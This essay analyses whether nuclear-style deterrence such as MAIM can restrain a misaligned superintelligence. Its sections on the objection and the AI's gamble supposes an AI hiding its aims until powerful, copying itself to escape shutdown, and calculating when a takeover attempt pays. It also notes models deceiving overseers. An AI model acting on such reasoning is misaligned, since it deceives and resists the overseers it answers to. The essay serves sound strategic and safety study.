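# Can Deterrence Guard Against a Misaligned Superintelligence? An Objection to Nuclear-Style AI Strategy and the Replies to It

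## What do deterrence proposals for AI say, and whom do they threaten?

Deterrence means dissuading someone from an action by making them expect it to fail or to do them more harm than good. States have always practised it, but most of the theory dates from after 1945, when strategists had to work out how two hostile powers could both have nuclear weapons without either using them. Some writers now want to apply that theory to AI. They think a company or government may soon build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and that rival states could use threats to keep one another from rushing to build it.

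The best-known proposal of this kind is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) put forward that March in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models. TIME published a shorter version for general readers, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the same week. Deterrence is one part of their strategy, and the rest concerns keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and keeping the United States competitive.

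### Denial, punishment and the nuclear standoff

Deterrence by denial threatens to make an action fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the action's failure. The Atlantic Council (2021), a Washington think tank, borrows the political scientist John Mearsheimer's account, in which punishment often means "threatening to destroy large portions of an opponent's civilian population and industry" and denial means convincing opponents that they will not get what they want on the battlefield. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that favours an international halt to work on superintelligence, gives less drastic examples. Arming an ally so that an invasion would bog down is denial. Threatening sanctions is punishment, since the invader may take the territory and still end up worse off.

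A threat also needs a red line, which is strategists' term for the act that a state declares will trigger its threatened response. The declaration can be fairly loose. The United States deliberately leaves it unclear what it would do if China attacked Taiwan, but as MIRI points out, the implicit red line is the start of a large-scale attack.

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the nuclear standoff in which any attacker expects a devastating strike in return. The United States was the only country with the bomb for about four years, until the Soviet test of 1949. Once both sides had large arsenals, each made part of its force very hard to find or destroy, mainly by putting missiles in submarines, so that it could retaliate even after the worst surprise attack. A leader considering a first strike then had to expect that it would not save his own cities, even if it ruined the enemy. This is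 deterrence almost purely by punishment. Neither side can stop the other's missiles, so an attack might well hit its targets, but the retaliation would make it pointless for any leader who wants his own country to survive.

### The argument for MAIM

MAIM takes over the mutual threat and points it at AI projects. The reasoning runs as follows.

1. Some state comes close to building superintelligence.
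2. If it keeps control of the system, it may gain a strategic monopoly, a dominance so complete that rivals, even nuclear-armed ones, cannot resist it.
3. If it loses control of the system, everyone may die, the state's own citizens included.
4. Its rivals are in danger either way, so they threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeds.
5. Expecting this, the state holds back.

Generals find the second step the most persuasive. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The fullest defence of the claim came six months later in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to a number of critics by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the same center. They imagine a state with exclusive use of superhuman AI scientists and engineers. It might develop missile defences good enough to cancel its rivals'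 nuclear deterrent, or cyberweapons that nobody else could withstand. They think the particular weapon matters less than the speed, because the leader would produce each new breakthrough before anyone had coped with the last. They also note that promises of good behaviour would not help, since Russia would not be reassured if America said the system was for peaceful purposes.

Steps two and three together imply that a state building a superintelligence threatens other states whether or not it keeps control of it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* says that such a state could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control, and everybody's if it loses control. The TIME article applies this argument to China. If Beijing pulled ahead of the American laboratories and was close to building a superintelligence, Washington would face a deep threat "regardless of whether Beijing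 could maintain control" and might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres. Beijing and Moscow would reason the same way about an American project.

Sabotage, in this debate, covers any covert, cyber or physical attack meant to disable a rival's AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja think capable states could carry it out today. The most advanced AI depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to hide easily underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and the best chips come from a handful of fragile supply chains. A state could protect itself against sabotage, but doing so would take time and money that it wanted for the race.

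Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder. It runs from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating in steps gives the other side a chance to back down and, as MIRI observes, lets the saboteur find out whether milder measures are enough. To reduce the danger, the proposal also advises states to explain their ladders to one another in advance, let rivals see more of what they are doing, and build data centres away from cities, so that an attack on a data centre does not kill thousands of people and start a war.

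The authors say that they do not advocate attacks, though the proposal is easily read as a call to bomb data centres. Much of MAIM is a forecast that states will start threatening one another's AI projects whether or not any strategist recommends it, and the authors want those threats to be orderly. Hendrycks and Khoja go further and argue that the threats are justified. In reply to critics at the research organisation RAND, who called threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive, they say that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that the threat against it is self-defence.

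MIRI most doubts the last step, where the state holds back. Sabotage might only slow a determined government, and one that believes its survival depends on winning may accept the delay and carry on.

### Where MAIM departs from MAD

MAIM resembles MAD more in name than in mechanism. Under MAD a state retaliates after an attack, while under MAIM it acts against a rival's superintelligence project before the danger exists. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAD is built on retaliation and MAIM on preemption, and they compare MAIM to the American efforts to stop Iran from getting a nuclear bomb. (The TIME article blurs this distinction by warning that a destabilizing project "will provoke retaliation".) Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM can work even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. A government that expects its project to be sabotaged has a reason not to start it.

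MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial, because the threat is that the project will fail. MIRI agrees, but notes that the top rungs of the escalation ladder, where the targets are no longer AI projects, amount to punishment. It suspects that a state would end up relying on those rungs if sabotage alone proved too weak.

MAD and MAIM also differ in what happens when the threat fails to deter. If MAD fails, retaliation comes after the missiles have landed and saves nobody. If a state ignores a MAIM threat, its rivals can still carry it out and perhaps stop the project. Hendrycks and Khoja use this difference to argue that MAIM would be useful even against a government determined to race at any cost, since it would at least slow the race and reveal the government's intentions.

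MAIM depends on intelligence services much more than nuclear deterrence does. A nuclear attack is obvious once it has happened, but a state that means to sabotage superintelligence in time has to know that it is coming. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point gives reasons to think this is hard. A data centre that has just crossed an important threshold releases nothing like the radioactive dust that British and American weather aircraft collected after the first Soviet bomb test in 1949, and even with that evidence, some senior officials in Washington refused to believe that the Soviets had tested a bomb.

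MAIM is also less ambitious than MAD, which has helped prevent nuclear war for most of a century. Hendrycks and Khoja need MAIM to hold only for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

### How a state could lose control

The third step of the argument, loss of control, has no counterpart in the nuclear case, and the rest of the dispute depends on it. An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that conflict with what its developers or humanity want. Developers train an advanced AI rather than writing its goals into it line by line, and they have no sure way to check what goals it ended up with. Misalignment is a nuisance in a weak system, but in a superintelligence it could lead to loss of control, where humans can no longer correct or stop the system, or can do so only in name.

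Hendrycks and colleagues describe three routes to that situation. People might gradually hand over decisions because the AI decides faster and better, until they could not take them back without wrecking an economy or army that depends on it. This could happen without any dramatic act, and humans may still formally approve the decisions. Somebody might also release an AI agent, a system that acts on its own over long stretches, without safeguards and able to keep itself running.

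The route that worries them most is an intelligence recursion, in which AIs design the next generation of AIs without humans. They imagine an AI that can do the work of a first-rate AI researcher at 100 times human speed. If its owners made 10,000 copies, the copies would supply, on paper, as much labour as a million human researchers. Real progress would be far slower, since researchers have to wait for experiments to run and for hardware to run them on. But even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year, and the people nominally in charge would have only that year to notice and fix whatever went wrong in each new generation.

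Recursion matters to both branches of the dilemma. It is the most likely way for one country to get so far ahead that the others cannot catch up, which answers the objection that China and the United States are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it is also a likely way for that country to lose control of its AIs, because they would have wide freedom to design their successors with little human oversight. Even the country's allies would have cause for alarm. For both reasons, Hendrycks and Khoja treat recursion as the natural red line. MIRI complained that the original paper never defined a red line precisely, though it noted that Hendrycks had since given the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research.

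The Modern War Institute essay identifies how AI differs from nuclear weapons. Nuclear security is mainly a matter of controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties. Even the closest Cold War fear, a doomsday device going off by accident, involved a crude machine with no will of its own. With AI, the system itself must also be controlled, and it may be cleverer than the people in charge of it.

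### Other borrowings from the nuclear age

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, called in TIME for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Those strikes would enforce a treaty, whereas MAIM can begin without one. Other writers start from the Cold War and give nearly the opposite advice. *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, a RAND paper by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough that nobody gains much by attacking it, whereas MAIM depends on every project staying vulnerable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a scholar of deterrence, also prefers resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurances, to threats of preventive war.

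Other proposals borrow from arms control. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips much like enriched uranium, as a scarce physical ingredient that officials can count and track. According to the TIME article, this would involve tight records of where chips go, built-in limits on what they may do, and federal powers to shut down smuggling routes. Proposals for inspection usually draw on the monitoring of nuclear sites and the Open Skies treaty, under which countries let one another's observation aircraft fly over their territory. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws on the long history of nuclear verification and urges experts to do the technical work now, even if a deal looks unlikely. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, discusses the test-ban talks of early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many on-site inspections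 a year each would accept. That summer they settled for a ban that left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from outside.

Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. These proposals all work by influencing people, such as heads of government, company directors and chip smugglers, whether through sabotage, inspections or export licences. This is easy to miss because it is so ordinary in foreign policy.

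### The objection and the reply

The objection is that these proposals do not threaten a superintelligence that has escaped human control. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, asks what a misaligned AI could offer as collateral, given that it has no territory, population or cities to lose. If no threat can restrain such a system, deterrence offers no protection against the gravest danger its proponents describe.

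Defenders of MAIM reply that its threats are aimed at governments. Some state has to build a misaligned superintelligence or let a company build it, and that state can be threatened because it has cities, budgets and leaders who want to stay in office. If the prospect of sabotage keeps the state from starting an intelligence recursion, there will be no escaped system to deter.

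## Why might a misaligned superintelligence be impossible to deter?

Written out in full, the objection to deterrence runs as follows.

1. A state or company may build a misaligned superintelligence and lose control of it.
2. A threat deters only a party that expects to do worse by defying it than by complying.
3. An escaped superintelligence would probably get what it wanted whatever humans threatened, and humans could do little to it if it failed.
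4. So threats would not deter it.
5. Losing control of a superintelligence is the gravest danger that proponents of AI deterrence describe.
6. So deterrence offers no protection against the gravest danger once the system has escaped.

Premise 2 is close to a definition, and premises 1 and 5 come from the case for MAIM itself. The conclusion covers only the time after an escape, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want MAIM to prevent one. That leaves premise 3 to examine. A powerful enough AI could ignore every threat humans made even if it weighed costs and benefits perfectly, so the argument doesn't depend on the AI being too alien or too fanatical to care about threats.

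### Who makes the objection

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), from the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, puts the argument most bluntly, warning that a rogue AI "might be impossible to deter or threaten". Generous, Cook and Pruet doubt that an uncontrolled AI intent on preserving itself would share the incentives that make human adversaries give way. They think sanctions, lawsuits and even bombing might stop working once the AI could copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy. Because their subject is American defence planning, they argue only as far as step 4 and don't judge MAIM. Gunitsky's question about what an AI could offer as collateral is relevant to premise 3.

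Better-known warnings often concern only premise 1. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a Senate subcommittee that AI at or above human level might become "an independent actor on the global stage" and resist human efforts to turn it off. He did not discuss whether anyone could deter it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that humans lose control by default if they build superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' summary (2025). This is also a claim about escape, and someone could accept it and still believe that threats would work afterwards.

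Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* compares AI with nuclear weapons on seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack crosses an unmistakable red line, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, and enough of the victim's weapons survive to strike back and are almost certain to get through. The weapons also stay under their owners' control, and everybody understands the situation. Wildeford and Delaney think AI clearly lacks the red line, the visibility, the attribution and the shared understanding, and they mark the other three conditions as doubtful.

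Two of their points touch on the objection. Unlike nuclear weapons, which cannot launch themselves, an advanced AI may find ways to escape human control. AI systems might also carry out attacks that nobody can trace, and they worry that a government would then have no culprit to retaliate against: "Who do you punish when an autonomous swarm with no clear operator attacks you?" They do not argue that the swarm itself would be immune to threats, and their article is mainly about whether China and the United States can deter each other. In a separate essay, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney counts the danger of a misaligned takeover in MAIM's favour, because it gives China one more reason to stop an American project.

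### MIRI's conditions, applied to an AI

The essay in which MIRI criticises MAIM contains a checklist for successful deterrence, and it helps to locate the trouble. It has seven conditions.

1. Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterrer can monitor the red line.
3. The deterrer can communicate it clearly.
4. The deterrer has a credible capability to carry out the threat.
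5. The deterrer has a credible will to do so, despite the cost to itself.
6. The threat is potent enough to outweigh what the other party would gain.
7. The other party responds to costs and benefits.

MIRI uses the list to judge threats between the American and Chinese governments and does not apply it to an AI. A superintelligence would still meet some of the conditions rather well.

A misaligned superintelligence would certainly know what humans had threatened, since it could read everything they published. It would probably also respond to what it stood to gain or lose. Generous and colleagues doubt this, but Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives a good reason to expect it. Wasting resources makes any final goal harder to reach, so even a badly misaligned system will look for the means that use the fewest resources. Governments may well respond less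 reliably to gains and losses, since an AI has no voters and, as MIRI notes, domestic politics and the psychology of particular leaders can push a state into risks that look irrational from outside.

Humans would have more trouble understanding the AI than it would have understanding them. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise that RAND ran four times, with current and former American officials among the players. It opens with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The players could not tell whether China, terrorists or a rogue AI was responsible, and they favoured incompatible responses, since one involved mobilising against China and another required its help. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had no known motives and did not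 communicate. Players asked for an analysis of the AI's psychology. Anyone trying to deter an AI would need one too, because it is hard to threaten what an adversary values without knowing what that is.

The red line is a worse problem. Humans could announce that they will delete any AI they catch copying itself to an outside server, and an AI that intends to take over probably has to do something similar. But humans would have to spot a few forbidden acts among the millions that a useful AI performs every day, and an AI that fears punishment has a strong reason to hide its aims until it is powerful enough to stop hiding them. Generous and colleagues cite research in which large models already deceive their overseers. They add that developers train AIs on public discussions of how to detect and counter malicious AI, which they compare to giving an adversary the war plans.

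A credible capability to shut down the AI looks doubtful once it has spread. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists as a fallacy the belief that "we can pull the plug if things go wrong". In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines ways to shut down a globally distributed AI. One option is to detonate nuclear warheads at high altitude so that the electromagnetic pulse burns out electronics below. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, ordinary building materials might shield much of the hardware, and the AI might restore itself from backups. The internet's redundancy would make it hard to shut down, and using other AIs to hunt the rogue system is speculative, since they could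 go rogue too. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable. However, he does not study methods to "deter, coerce, or persuade" a rogue AI and expects them to be a critical part of any overall strategy, so he does not support the full objection.

Copies can also make the threat of destruction less effective. A person who expects to die if a coup fails has something to lose, but an AI that cares only about a goal need not care which copy achieves it. If a thousand copies share the goal, destroying 999 of them only delays the work, because the last copy can continue it.

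Humans may also lack the will to retaliate, because retaliation would hurt them too. Under MAD, a leader who retaliates has already lost his cities. But a government that fired an electromagnetic pulse at a rogue AI would wreck power grids and communications that its citizens still had and that it might need to keep fighting. Vermeer points out that Russia or China could also mistake the detonations that produce the pulse for a nuclear first strike. In Thompson's model, a threat to punish an AI is credible only if carrying it out would harm humans less than tolerating what the AI does. A patient AI could exploit this by taking a little at a time and keeping each loss smaller than the harm from retaliating.

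A superintelligence might even deter humans, who have many cities to lose. *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (2021) considers a superintelligence that acquires the ability to destroy humankind in order to set up its own version of mutual assured destruction.

### The AI's gamble

MIRI's condition about potency lends itself to arithmetic. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100 and continued compliance at 20. A failed attempt is worth 0, minus whatever punishment *F* humans inflict. The numbers are invented, and they measure how much the AI wants each outcome, so any taste or distaste for risk is already in them. If *p* is the AI's chance of success, an attempt is worth 100*p* − (1 − *p*)*F* on average. The threat works only if that comes to less than 20, which means

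*F* > (100*p* − 20) / (1 − *p*).

If the AI has a 50 per cent chance of taking over, the punishment has to exceed 60 to deter it. At 95 per cent, the punishment has to exceed 1,500, and at 99 per cent, 7,900. The requirement climbs steeply because humans can punish only a failed takeover. At 99 per cent, the AI fails one time in a hundred, so the punishment has to be enormous to affect its choice.

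It is hard to see where an enormous penalty would come from. The calculation already gives a value of 0 to the outcome where humans destroy the AI and it achieves nothing, so *F* counts only what they could do to it beyond that. If shutdown is the only threat, *F* is 0 and the AI attempts a takeover whenever its chance of success is above one in five.

When its chance of success is below one in five, the same AI behaves, though its goals and its indifference to human welfare are unchanged. This is the best reason to think that threats could restrain weak misaligned AIs. It also suggests that humans would do better to lower *p* than to raise *F*, since cutting the AI's chance of success from 95 per cent to 50 per cent reduces the punishment required from 1,500 to 60. In the language of nuclear strategy, denial is far easier here than punishment. The AI acts on its own estimate of its chances,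 so hidden alarms and realistic tests might restrain an AI that could in fact have won.

Humans can also change the value of compliance. The table gives the punishment needed when the AI values compliance at 0, 20, 60 and 90.

| AI's chance of success | Compliance worth 0 | Worth 20 | Worth 60 | Worth 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | none | none | none |
| 50% | 100 | 60 | none | none |
| 95% | 1,900 | 1,500 | 700 | 100 |
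| 99% | 9,900 | 7,900 | 3,900 | 900 |

Each extra point of value the AI gets from complying reduces the punishment needed to deter it by two points if its chance of conquest is 50 per cent, and by a hundred points if its chance is 99 per cent. So the stronger the AI, the more useful an offer is compared with a threat, although at 99 per cent only an offer nearly as good as conquest would make threats unnecessary.

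*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) sets up a similar choice but lets humans act too, by either trusting the AI or shutting it down pre-emptively. If the AI would do at least as well by fighting humans who trust it as by cooperating with them, humans who foresee this will strike first, and conflict is the only equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither side would want to change alone). If the AI would do better by cooperating, peace is also an equilibrium, but conflict remains one because each side may attack if it expects the other to.

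### Offers instead of threats

The first column of the table may be the realistic one. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that a misaligned AI gains almost nothing by behaving well under present law. The AI is its developer's property, and a developer whose AI shares 40 per cent of the developer's goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The AI therefore expects to be shut down or reprogrammed whatever it does, so the threat of further penalties does little to deter it. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, both have ties to Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, yet they agree with half of the objection, that AIs as the law now treats them "have nothing to lose, so threats of punishment cannot deter".

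They propose giving AIs something to lose, namely the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. They think a promise not to switch the AI off would not be enough, because humans could not credibly commit to keeping it as AIs grew more capable. A peace treaty would also fail, because after a breach there would be nobody left to sue. Ordinary trade would avoid both problems, because each deal, such as computing power in exchange for a cancer cure, would be small enough for a court to enforce and would leave both sides better off. Over many deals, the expected gains from peace would come to exceed what either side could win by destroying the other, and an AI with property and future deals to lose would have reason to fear a fine.

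*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and would give an AI inalienable ownership of its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and of the hardware it needs, so that violent takeover becomes "an inefficient strategy". But an AI whose hardware nobody may touch is also harder to stop. If such rights raised the value of compliance from 20 to 60 but also raised the chance of a successful takeover from 50 to 95 per cent, the punishment needed to deter it would rise from 60 to 700. Salib and Goldstein think a related worry, that AIs would use their earnings to gain power, is less serious than it looks. Their view is most convincing for the AIs they mainly have in mind, which are at least as capable as humans but only "moderately powerful".

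In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that incentive methods for controlling AI fail if they rely on a balance of power and one system becomes strong enough to disregard everyone else. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) favours cooperation with AIs but concedes that once they surpass human capabilities, humans "cannot enforce an equilibrium any longer".

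Thompson grants all this and still thinks that catastrophe is avoidable. In his model an AI wants zinc, which humans own. A moderately powerful AI buys the zinc if humans can credibly punish theft, but a far stronger one can evade any punishment, so he looks for restraints that do not depend on it. Rival superintelligences are one. If humans can move their production from one AI's territory to another's, each AI has a reason not to rob them of everything. (Thompson allows that the AIs might collude, in which case this protection disappears.)

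Even a single dominant AI might not seize everything it can, since people left with nothing will produce less next year. Suppose it could either seize 100 units of zinc now and 10 a year afterwards, or tax humans 40 units every year. Thompson's formula implies that it will prefer to tax them as long as it values next year's zinc at two-thirds or more of this year's. He expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be at least that patient. And if the AI has no long-term stake in humanity, humans can refuse to produce more than they need to live on until it pays in advance.

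These arguments all depend on the AI wanting something from humans that it cannot get more easily without them. Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage, the principle that a party that is better at everything still gains by leaving its less valuable work to others. This shows that the AI would do better to trade with humans than to leave them idle, but not that trade is better than putting their farmland and electricity to some other use. Thompson also accepts that the dominant AI, which Thompson calls a "rational autocrat", might enslave people, feeding them because they work. Humanity would survive but lose control, and human threats of punishment would have played no part in its survival.

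Another possible restraint more closely resembles MAD. AIs today depend on people to make chips, run power stations and repair cables, so an AI that killed everybody would eventually stop running too, without anyone having to retaliate. Governments could try to prolong this dependence by keeping chip factories and power grids under human control, or by designing data centres that cannot operate without human staff. This would protect people's lives better than their freedom, because an AI might find it easier to rule the workers it needs than to do without them. The protection would also last only until robots could do these jobs, and an AI could comply until then.

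## Does aiming deterrence at states answer the objection?

Defenders of MAIM can accept that nobody could deter a superintelligence after it escaped. Hendrycks and colleagues come close to saying so, warning that once a single powerful AI gets loose "there may be no wrestling back control". The threat has to frighten the presidents and generals who could allow such a system to be built, rather than the AI.

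Their paper describes MAIM as a strategy that "constrains the intent of superpowers" and says it works only if dangerous AI capabilities stay "restricted to rational actors". That phrase is meant to separate responsible states from terrorists and small pariah regimes, though a misaligned superintelligence might also be perfectly rational in an economist's sense. In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), a podcast interview for the legal publication Lawfare, Hendrycks uses "rogue actors" to mean terrorists and anyone imprudent, irrational or careless of their own survival, and he relies on threats only between states.

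The most direct reply to the objection is a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, which asks whom a government should punish if an AI swarm with no clear operator attacked it. The commenter, who defends the proposal, answers that "MAIM is not about attacks that AIs perform" but about AI projects that rival states can sabotage. The commenter adds that a state has a reason to sabotage a project it thinks is likely to get out of control. On this view, the danger of an uncontrollable AI helps make the threat of sabotage believable.

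### What the defenders leave to other measures

Hendrycks and colleagues match each threat to national security with a response. They describe three routes to loss of control and assign deterrence to only one, the intelligence recursion. This choice makes sense because a recursion on the scale they fear needs enormous data centres and a government willing to allow it, so a rival knows whom to threaten and what to attack.

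The paper proposes dealing with unleashed AI agents through nonproliferation, which means tracking chips, protecting model weights from theft and building safeguards into publicly available AI systems. One person can release an agent, and that person may want it to cause a disaster. The paper treats such people as too unpredictable to deter, so it proposes limiting what they can do.

The paper recommends better forecasting and fiduciary duties, such as the loyalty and candour a lawyer owes a client, to address the gradual handover of decisions to AI. An AI adviser would have to keep people properly informed and get their consent to important decisions, while forecasting tools would help them see where those decisions lead. Sabotage would be of little use here, because a rival state is unlikely to bomb a data centre over a company's decision to automate its purchasing. Hendrycks and colleagues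 claim only that a standoff between states may curtail "many loss of control scenarios".

### Why rivalry makes leaders gamble

Threatening states helps only if rivalry between them is a large part of why they would lose control of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think it is. They expect some officials in an AI race to accept a 10 per cent or greater risk of losing control if the alternative is falling behind. They compare this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which expressed the view that losing to communism was worse than risking nuclear war.

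Hendrycks and colleagues contrast a 20 per cent risk of disaster with the risk accepted before the first atomic test. Scientists on the Manhattan Project feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. Calculations put the risk below that, so the test went ahead. A 20 per cent risk is almost 70,000 times Compton's limit. If two states each took an independent 20 per cent gamble, the chance of at least one disaster would be 36 per cent, and with three states it would be 49 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "global Russian roulette".

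They place the fear that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere after Germany's defeat, but Oppenheimer took the problem to Compton in 1942, when the Americans still believed they were racing the Germans to the bomb. So people in a desperate race can still set strict limits on risk, at least when physicists can calculate the risk and show that it is tiny, which nobody can yet do for a recursion.

A more mechanical reason to expect a race to be dangerous is that safeguards slow a project down. Testing them uses computing power that could go into building the next system, and having people review research done by AI systems limits the whole project to human speed. Hendrycks says in the Lawfare interview that competition largely determines what AI companies do, and that their safety work matters much less than whether states deter one another.

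Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this pressure in *Racing to the precipice* (2013). In their model, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each team has a given capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 minus enmity to each losing team, where enmity measures how much that team minds losing.

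Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader is too careful, the other team can overtake it by taking more risk. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 1, meaning that losing is as bad as a disaster, the safety level is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. The risk falls to 60 per cent if enmity is 0.5, and to zero if enmity is 0.2.

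MAIM could help in such a race in two ways. If no state can win a strategic monopoly, coming second is less frightening, which lowers enmity. And if rivals sabotage the most reckless project, cutting safety stops being a way to win. But *Racing to the precipice* also finds that the danger rises as teams learn more about one another. A leader that discovers a rival close behind knows that being careful could lose it the race. The transparency proposed as part of MAIM could therefore make a race worse unless the states that can see a dangerous project can also stop it.

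### The state's choice

The teams in that model cannot choose whether to race, which is the choice deterrence is supposed to influence. A simpler example includes that choice. Suppose a state's leaders value a superintelligence they control at 100, the status quo at 50, a sabotaged project at 40 and loss of control at 0. If they believe the risk of losing control is 20 per cent, racing without interference is worth 80 to them, so they race. Now suppose a rival threatens sabotage that has a chance *q* of succeeding. Racing is then worth 80(1 − *q*) + 40*q*, which is less than the status quo's 50 only if *q* exceeds 75 per cent.

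In general, the threat deters if

*q* > (*R* − *H*) / (*R* − *S*),

where *R* is the value of an undisturbed race, *H* the value of holding back and *S* the value of a sabotaged project.

Leaders who put the risk at 2 per cent value the race at 98, and sabotage deters them if its chance of success exceeds about 83 per cent. The threshold is barely higher for leaders who see no risk. MAIM could therefore restrain even a government that dismisses the risk of misalignment, which is a real strength. If leaders believe the risk is 60 per cent, racing is worth only 40 to them and the state holds back without any threat. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

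This calculation doesn't include the AI's preferences. The threat has to work on the leaders before the AI exists, so it doesn't matter whether the AI would fear punishment. The harder it would be to restrain an escaped superintelligence, the more reason a state has not to build one. The claim that nobody can deter an escaped AI therefore gives states a further reason to hold back, although it is meant to count against MAIM. If humans could strike a tolerable bargain with an escaped AI, so that loss of control was worth 30 instead of 0, leaders who put the risk at 60 per cent would value racing at 58 and go ahead.

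The 60 per cent case is less reassuring than it looks because it assumes that the rival also holds back. Suppose instead that the rival will race whatever happens, and that living under its superintelligence would be worth 10 to the state. If the winner has a 60 per cent chance of losing control, staying out is worth 4, while joining with an even chance of winning is worth 22. So the state joins, even though it thinks disaster is more likely than not. It would still join if it believed the risk was 99 per cent, because a disaster would destroy it whether or not it took part.

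*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same bleak result in a fuller model, where the players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. Advocates of racing often see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, partly because racing makes an opponent more likely to race too. My example omits that effect because it holds the rival's choice fixed. It also assumes that a second racer adds no risk.

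Sabotage gives a frightened state an alternative to joining the race. Suppose it can stop the rival's project 80 per cent of the time, and that success restores the status quo. If the state believes the risk is 60 per cent, staying out and sabotaging the rival is worth about 41, compared with 22 for joining. At 20 per cent, joining is slightly better, at 44 to 42, but only if the state ignores the rival's ability to sabotage its project in turn.

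### Is sabotage any worse than stopping?

This reasoning depends on the gap between 50 for the status quo and 40 for a sabotaged project. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, the RAND commentary on the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the gap is large. They argue that halting AI development would impose "essentially the same costs" on a state as an attack, because the state loses its programme either way, so it may as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails.

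The arithmetic supports them. If a sabotaged project is worth 49, sabotage has to succeed about 97 per cent of the time to deter leaders who put the risk at 20 per cent. If it is worth 50, even certain sabotage would only leave them indifferent. And if they could rebuild quickly, a sabotaged project might be worth more to them than the status quo, and then no threat of sabotage would deter them.

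Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would at least slow a state that raced anyway, and they doubt that a state would keep going regardless if it expected its rivals to escalate. In the example, if escalation brought further penalties that cut the value of a sabotaged project from 40 to 20, the rate at which sabotage must succeed to deter the state would fall from 75 to 50 per cent. But those penalties are a form of punishment, which carries a risk of war.

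Their better answer is that rivals can push the state towards safer methods by aiming the threat at especially risky ones, such as a recursion. Rehman and colleagues compare risking sabotage with giving up the whole programme, but MAIM does not ask for that. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spare data centres that only run everyday AI services. If slower development under human supervision is worth 60 to the state, and its rivals tolerate it, sabotage again needs to succeed only half the time to deter the riskier methods. As with the AI's gamble, a better reward for complying can replace part of the threat.

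The table shows how often sabotage must succeed in each case.

| Believed risk of losing control | Sabotaged project worth 40 | Worth 49 | Worth 20 | Worth 40, with slower work worth 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 83% | 98% | 62% | 66% |
| 20% | 75% | 97% | 50% | 50% |
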